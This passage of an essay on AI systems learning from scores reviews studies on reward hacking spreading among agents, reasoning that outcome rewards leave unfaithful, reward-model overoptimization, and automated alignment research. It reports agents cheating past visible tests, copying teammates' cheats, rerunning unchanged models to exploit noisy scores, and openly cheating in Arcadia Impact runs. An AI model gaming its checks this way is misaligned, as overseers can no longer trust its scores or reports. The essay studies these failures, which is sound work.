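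Searches that share results also have the problem that high-scoring cheats can spread by copying. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Of those who then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated. Most agents copied even a cheat labelled as rejected. AlphaEvolve's database of high-scoring programs spreads good ideas in the same way, so switching off sharing to stop cheats would also stop good ideas from spreading.

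### Right answers with poor reasoning

A mathematician reading a solution relies on the reasoning to decide whether to believe the answer. On tasks where nobody can check the answer itself, the reasoning may be the only evidence for it. Reinforcement learning on checked answers rewards only the final result, so it could improve a model's answers without making its reasoning any more trustworthy.

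Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this on 40 kinds of puzzle, mainly with a 3-billion-weight model. They cut the model's written reasoning short at every point and made it answer at once. If *p*<sub>*k*</sub> is the probability it gives its eventual answer after *k* of the *T* tokens of reasoning, the *causal importance* of the reasoning is

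CIR = (1/*T*) Σ<sub>*k*=1…*T*</sub> JS(*p*<sub>*k*</sub>, *p*<sub>*T*</sub>)

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are. A model that is 90 per cent sure of its answer before it starts, and stays 90 per cent sure throughout, gets a CIR of 0, since its reasoning changed nothing. One that goes from 10 to 90 per cent halfway through gets about 0.27, measured in bits. A second measure, *sufficiency*, asks whether another model can get the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question.

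Training raised accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On a task about rearranging a grid of numbers, for example, the model could become more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Yu and colleagues then trained models to answer directly, without reasoning first, and this worked about as well on the tasks where reasoning had ended up unimportant. Those tasks apparently didn't require reasoning, so the reward didn't favor good reasoning. Both measures reliably improved on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

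The models are small and the puzzles fairly simple, and the problem seems fixable. Adding the two measures to the reward, or first training on a few good examples, improved the reasoning without lowering accuracy. But the added measures are also scores, and a high sufficiency score doesn't mean that every step is present or correct.

### Learning from people's judgement

If no measurement fits the goal, developers can use people's opinions as the score. Silver and Sutton object that a learner then can't discover anything its raters fail to appreciate. A more immediate problem is that people can't rate millions of answers, so developers train a second network, a *reward model*, to predict people's ratings and use its predictions as the learner's score.

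Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a learner tries too hard. They let one large reward model play the part of the human raters, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and used the smaller ones to select answers. When a system writes *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted rating, the gain in the true rating follows

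*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*), with *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*)

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write. The constant *α* reflects how well the predicted rating works at first, and *β* reflects how quickly it fails. The true rating rises until *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and then falls, while the predicted rating keeps rising. If the peak is at *d* = 2, it corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 24 million would then erase the whole gain, if the formula held that far. Larger reward models with more training data delay the decline.

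When imperfect judgement guides a search, more computation improves the results at first but eventually makes them worse. In Go, where the rules determine the winner exactly, more computation continues to improve play.

Rubrics may raise the ceiling somewhat by splitting one hard judgement into several easier ones. For a medical answer, the items might include whether the answer recommends urgent care and whether it warns about a drug interaction. An AI judge marks each item, and the reward is the weighted share of items the answer satisfies. Gunjal and colleagues (2025) report in *Rubrics as Rewards* that this trained models better than a single overall rating from an AI judge. Their medical benchmark also uses rubrics, however, so the result can't show whether the answers improved in ways that no rubric lists. A rubric is still what Silver and Sutton call prejudgement, because someone has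 to know in advance what a good answer contains.

### Two studies of automated research

Two studies from Anthropic and its fellows programme in August 2026 tested AI systems on AI safety research. A program scored every idea in one study, while the models in the other had to judge which ideas were good without trying them out.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five AI agents the job of correcting a bad habit in a small language model, such as deception or flattering the user. There were ten such habits. Each agent read the literature, devised a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one processor, saw the score and tried again, for up to two days. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

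(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. A method with shares of 80, 80 and 0 per cent has an ordinary average of 53 per cent but a geometric mean of zero, so a method couldn't score well if it failed on one benchmark. The best methods closed between 26 per cent of the gap (for flattery) and 96 per cent (for exploiting rewards). For all ten habits, they also helped on a benchmark the agents never saw.

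For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the habits. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues decline to call this a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also inflated because it is the best of about 150 noisy measurements. Of the 39 methods that the researchers excluded for cheating, 26 exploited this noise by just rerunning an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance.

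The gain was more in performance than in novelty. For flattery, 98 per cent of the agents' methods followed one published approach. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered new, the judge rated the results more original than the human ideas. In a separate test with simulated conversations, the new method for power-seeking did much better than the usual one, but the new method for flattery did worse.

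The other study, *TASTE*, measured judgement. Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten safety researchers to score research proposals, then asked models which of two proposals a researcher had preferred. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77 per cent for another experienced researcher. Guessing would get 50 per cent, give or take about 5 points, and no other model did clearly better than guessing. Showing the models examples of the researchers' preferences helped only some of them, and their explanations suggest that they often used the examples to find shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher likes.

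AI systems seem able to do research when they have a score to measure their progress, but may have trouble judging their work without one. I wouldn't conclude that they can't judge it, because people also did badly without feedback.

On three of the seven habits in Chen and colleagues' study, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. In Baig and colleagues' study, the researchers initially agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time. Agreement reached 77 per cent after they discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements with a clear difference in score.

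Human judgement can be informative even when agreement is low. If one proposal in each pair is better and raters make independent mistakes, raters who are right 62 per cent of the time would agree 53 per cent of the time. Averaging the judgements of many such raters would give a useful score. A commenter on the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE* also points out that people had only about ten minutes per proposal, while the models wrote little and couldn't search the web. The best model improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it reasoned for longer.

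The test's correct answers are the researchers' preferences, so a model with better judgement would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. A low score can therefore mean poor judgement or merely different judgement, and only carrying out the proposals could show which. *TastyBench* used a measure closer to results, the rate at which papers gain citations. Models predicted this badly too, but the benchmark's creators suspect that citations are a flawed measure of good research.

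Errors that raters share are harder to remove than careless ones. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could badly mislead people even if no AI system tries to deceive them, because many studies would share assumptions, methods and an underlying model. If the errors in any two studies have a correlation of 0.3, the average of a thousand studies is about as reliable as the average of three independent ones.

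### When the world answers slowly

A grounded reward measures consequences, so it isn't limited by human raters' judgment, but consequences can take a long time to measure. Chen and colleagues' agents could try about 150 methods per habit because each took half an hour to train. If each had taken a week, five agents working in parallel would have needed 30 weeks. Chen and colleagues expect slow testing to matter because some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on its own for days. They worry that progress on safety will then fall behind progress on abilities that are quicker to test.

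Something similar could happen in other sciences. If AI makes hypotheses quicker to produce but no quicker to test, testing becomes the bottleneck and untested hypotheses pile up. A longer list does no harm if the best hypotheses reach the laboratory sooner, but that requires choosing them before they are tested, a skill the models lacked in Baig and colleagues' study.

A simulator can give faster answers, as long as it is accurate for the solutions the search tries. Lehman and colleagues describe an attempt to evolve a controller for the cable that stops an aircraft as it lands. The simulator scored each controller by the forces on the plane and pilot. The search arrived at a force so large that it overflowed the computer's memory and registered as zero, so a landing that would have killed the pilot got a perfect score.

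Silver and Sutton propose that agents learn their own model of the world and keep correcting it. A health assistant could predict how a gym membership or a podcast would affect a user's sleep and heart rate, recommend one, and compare the prediction with what happened. The agent learns more from each observation this way, but it must still wait a year for effects that take that long to appear. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to forecast which experiments will work, so that researchers can use slow tests on the most promising candidates.

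### Two forecasts

Silver and Sutton think that flexible rewards can let AI systems learn open-ended tasks from experience. The designer doesn't need to find the right score at the start, because users' satisfaction keeps correcting the choice of measurements. For example, if a language tutor rewarded for exam results teaches exam tricks and the pupil still can't hold a conversation, the pupil's complaint changes the score.

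Chen and colleagues' results give this some support. Methods that improved several benchmarks at once also worked on new ones, whereas optimising a single benchmark did not produce a general improvement. The weak point is the reliance on users, because the score improves only as fast as they notice faults, and they may never notice one that takes expertise to see.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They still call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. Some results from 2026 fit their description fairly well. AI systems proved that VP ≠ VNP, while the best model in Baig and colleagues' study did only slightly better than chance at predicting which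 proposals safety researchers would prefer. But that study covered only 92 pairs of proposals in one field, which is weak evidence for a chasm and even weaker evidence that it is growing.

The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because a task can move from one kind to the other. Once people had written several benchmarks for deception, which looks like an open-ended problem, agents could work on it much as AlphaEvolve works on matrix multiplication. How far learning can go on such tasks then depends on how many of them people can measure without losing what they cared about. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three attempts made at the organisation Arcadia Impact, suggests that this is difficult even for specialists. The measurements often failed to capture the intent of the research question, and the agents sometimes cheated openly to score higher.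 Chen and colleagues also point out that there is no benchmark to improve for a failure that nobody has noticed yet.
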